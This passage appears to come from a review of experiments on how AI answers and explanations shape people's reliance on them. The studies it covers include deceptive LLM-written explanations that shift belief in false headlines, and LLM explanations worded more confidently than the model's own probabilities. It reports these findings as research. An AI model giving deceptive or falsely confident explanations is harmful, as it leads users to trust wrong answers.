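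*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that compared written explanations with other kinds of help. The participants were university science and technology students, who earned money for each correct answer. Two experiments used visual puzzles in which eight pictures in a grid follow hidden rules and the person chooses the missing ninth from eight options.

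In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. They could change their answer at each stage. The LLM Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied answers and written explanations in one half of the session, and a specialised image model supplied answers with heatmaps in the other.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
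| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate. Adding an explanation increased their confidence but not their accuracy. The increase was statistically significant but small, and the averages combine written explanations with heatmaps. Some of the increase might have come from having longer to think, since no students saw the puzzle a third time without an explanation.

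In the second experiment, 100 students were given ten picture puzzles, and in the third, 80 students were given ten questions from the American law-school admission test. The students were divided into groups of 20, and each group saw one kind of help throughout. Cohen and colleagues chose the questions so that the AI was right on six of every ten. Some groups saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each option was correct.

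| Task | Help | Agreement rate | Error recovery rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture puzzles | None | Does not apply | Does not apply | 24.6% |
| | AI's answer and LLM explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| | AI's answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law exam | AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| | AI's answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
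| | AI's answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| | AI's answer and LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the picture puzzles, every kind of AI help more than doubled accuracy, but no kind was reliably better than another. Students with written explanations caught 13 of the AI's 80 wrong answers, while those with probabilities caught 30. The difference in error recovery across the four groups with AI help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). It is also hard to interpret because the written explanations came from Claude and the probabilities from the image model. The researchers also selected ten puzzles separately for each group, so the errors in one set may have been easier to spot.

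The students did not fully use the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that a computer would have scored 69.5% by accepting the AI's answer whenever its top probability led the next by more than ten points, and otherwise keeping the student's answer. The students who saw the same probabilities scored 60.5%.

Written explanations did much better on the law exam. The accuracy formula shows where the gain came from:

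with LLM explanations: 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 53.5% + 19.0% = 72.5%

with the answer only: 0.6 × 62.5% + 0.4 × 27.5% = 37.5% + 11.0% = 48.5%

Accepting more right answers accounted for 16 points of the 24-point difference, and correcting more wrong ones accounted for the other eight. In many other experiments, people who accepted more right answers also accepted more wrong ones. These students improved on both, and they scored higher than the AI's 60%. The experiment could not establish whether this was complementary performance, because nobody worked without AI. The students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

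The improvement in error recovery is less certain than the improvement in accuracy. The paper reports the same test result for both, so at least one of them is probably a copying error. Students with LLM explanations corrected 38 of 80 wrong answers, compared with 22 with the answer only, 28 with probabilities and 29 with the expert's explanation. In a simple test on these counts, the difference among the four groups falls just short of statistical significance.

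Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written problems. A student can compare a sentence about an argument with the argument itself, but must translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture. This is plausible and fits the idea that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer.

The format of the text may matter as much. For the law exam, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options, so a student who doubted the AI's choice could read about the alternatives, much as Miller's evaluative AI would allow. These summaries may also have made the questions easier to understand, particularly for students reading in a second language. The researchers required adequate English but did not test it.

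The models differed as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers gave it the counts. On the law exam, ChatGPT-5 often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer, which may be why probabilities helped so little there. The image model's probabilities were more spread out.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate these causes. They also did not calculate in advance how many people they needed, and groups of 20 can easily produce a misleading ranking. The 17-point lead over the expert-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from testing one model, ten questions and one way of writing explanations.

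### Reliance without better judgment

A larger experiment found no such benefit. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people online. Half predicted whether students would pass a course, and the other half whether people earned more than $108,000 a year. They saw a table of facts about each person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. After each of the 20 cases, they learned the correct answer.

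A quarter of the participants saw only the predictions. The others also saw an explanation several paragraphs long, which appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. The researchers had asked GPT-4o to make the explanation neutral, persuasive, or in the style of propaganda and logical fallacies.

The narratives explained away facts that didn't fit the prediction. In one case, GPT-4o predicted a high income for a woman who worked only 28 hours a week. The neutral version acknowledged that this was less than full time but added that managers often receive bonuses. The propaganda version called her short hours "a strategic choice". The prompt required GPT-4o to give its prediction before the explanation, so every explanation justified an answer it had already given.

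Accuracy did not differ reliably between the four groups. People followed the AI's predictions reliably more often with neutral narratives than with predictions alone. The persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect, while the propaganda version did not reliably increase how often people followed the AI. The propaganda version made people take longer to decide, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared.

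An unplanned analysis suggests why extra reliance on a fairly good AI did not improve accuracy. People accepted more of the AI's predictions, both right and wrong, and the increase was at least as large for the wrong ones. At 70% accuracy, a one-point rise in agreement with right predictions offsets a rise of only about 2.3 points in agreement with wrong ones. People who saw only the predictions were somewhat better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

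More persuasive narratives did not lower accuracy, although Marusich and colleagues had expected them to. The data also show no reliable effect on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, but when the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, those models' texts also differed between styles in similar ways.

In that experiment, the narratives supported whatever the AI had predicted and were not meant to deceive. An LLM can also write reasons for a claim that someone knows to be false. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,192 people. About half judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia. The study appeared in 2025 as *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*.

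Participants rated each of 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labeled each statement true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Half saw only the label, and the others also saw a reason for it. About half of the labels were wrong. GPT-3 wrote the reasons by completing sentences such as "This is TRUE because", and the researchers kept the better ones.

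| Type of headline | Effect of a wrong label on belief | Additional effect of a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline labelled true | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True headline labelled false | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The label caused most of the harm, and adding the explanation increased it by a little under half. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that this is because false claims are more novel and emotional, but the limits of the rating scale could explain part of the difference. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one.

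People who did well on a short test of reflective thinking were not reliably better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. However, they rated their own knowledge, and a test of it might have given a different result.

One example raises doubts about how carefully the researchers checked the trivia. They list "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classify the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This item does not affect the results for headlines.

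### Length and misplaced confidence

An LLM internally assigns a probability to each possible answer, and this is often a useful guide to whether the answer is right. However, the model can assign an answer a low probability and still word it with complete confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how much of the information in these probabilities reaches the reader.

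In their experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities scored 75–78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59–60%. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy.

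In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version was a sentence of about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in the answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with the single sentence.

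The diet app's empty explanations had a similar effect, but this text had content that most readers could not evaluate. The questions ranged from secondary school to professional level, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at judging the answers.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why LLMs' explanations sound more confident than the models are. One is that developers train LLMs on people's choices between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The other is that a model that has given an answer may then write whatever best fits it, just as people tend to overrate an option they have chosen.

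Wording can correct some of this. The researchers selected the cases in which the explanation's tone matched the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In these cases, people's confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, their own answers did not become more accurate, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to find better ones. When they rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own answer was right only 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time.

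### What helped people notice errors

Sources let readers check an answer without already knowing the subject. Kim and colleagues tested them in their main experiment, in which 308 people each answered eight factual questions with the help of an imaginary LLM called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included three links. They chose questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answers often seemed plausible.

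The last two columns show the results of applying the accuracy formula to the measured rates. Theta was right half the time in the experiment, and the final column shows the accuracy that the same behaviour would produce with a much better model.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Total right if the AI is 50% accurate | Total right if the AI is 90% accurate |
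|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Sources on their own made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Sources alone work best when the AI is unreliable, but adding an explanation helps more than it hurts when the AI is good, because there are few wrong answers to accept.

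Reading the links cannot fully explain their effect, since 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Some wrote that links made an answer more credible whether or not they opened them. Trusting unopened links is risky because, although the links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, an LLM can also cite pages that do not support its claims or do not exist. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, though the people who opened one may also have been more careful in general.

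People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which simple division shows is about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so these three answers may have been less believable anyway.

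Similarly, Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines less when the conclusion did not follow from the reason, although the faulty logic made no reliable difference for true headlines. They conclude that teaching people to recognise invalid arguments would help. This would not help against a valid argument from a false premise, which readers can detect only by knowing or checking the facts.

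Experts also look for evidence they can check. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams with AI partners built on various LLMs. In one part of the game, each team agreed on its own answer, read the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI partners, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, which was better than the 77.6% they would have scored by choosing a correct AI answer whenever there was one.

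Explanations that cited specific clues from the question made teams 12% more likely to give up a wrong answer. But the features that made an explanation convincing were mostly different from those that indicated a right answer. Explanations for right answers tended to show a good understanding of the question and coherent reasoning, while players were drawn to explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. Of the strongest predictors, only evidence from the question was associated with both convincing explanations and right answers.

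Agreement also strongly influenced teams, and could mislead them. If both AI partners gave the same right answer, teams that had given a different one usually switched. But if one partner repeated the team's own mistake, the team rejected the other partner's right answer 64.5% of the time. The AI partners used confidence scores inconsistently, so the scores were little help in settling disagreements. These patterns come from live games, so Gor and colleagues cannot be sure what caused the players' decisions.

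Designers can also try to make people more careful with any LLM's advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three ways to do this with 400 people, who answered law-exam questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar. One design added a warning to check the advice, another highlighted words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and the third gave guidance but left users to work out the answer. The designs reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people use less advice overall, including good advice. Only the warning improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law exam.
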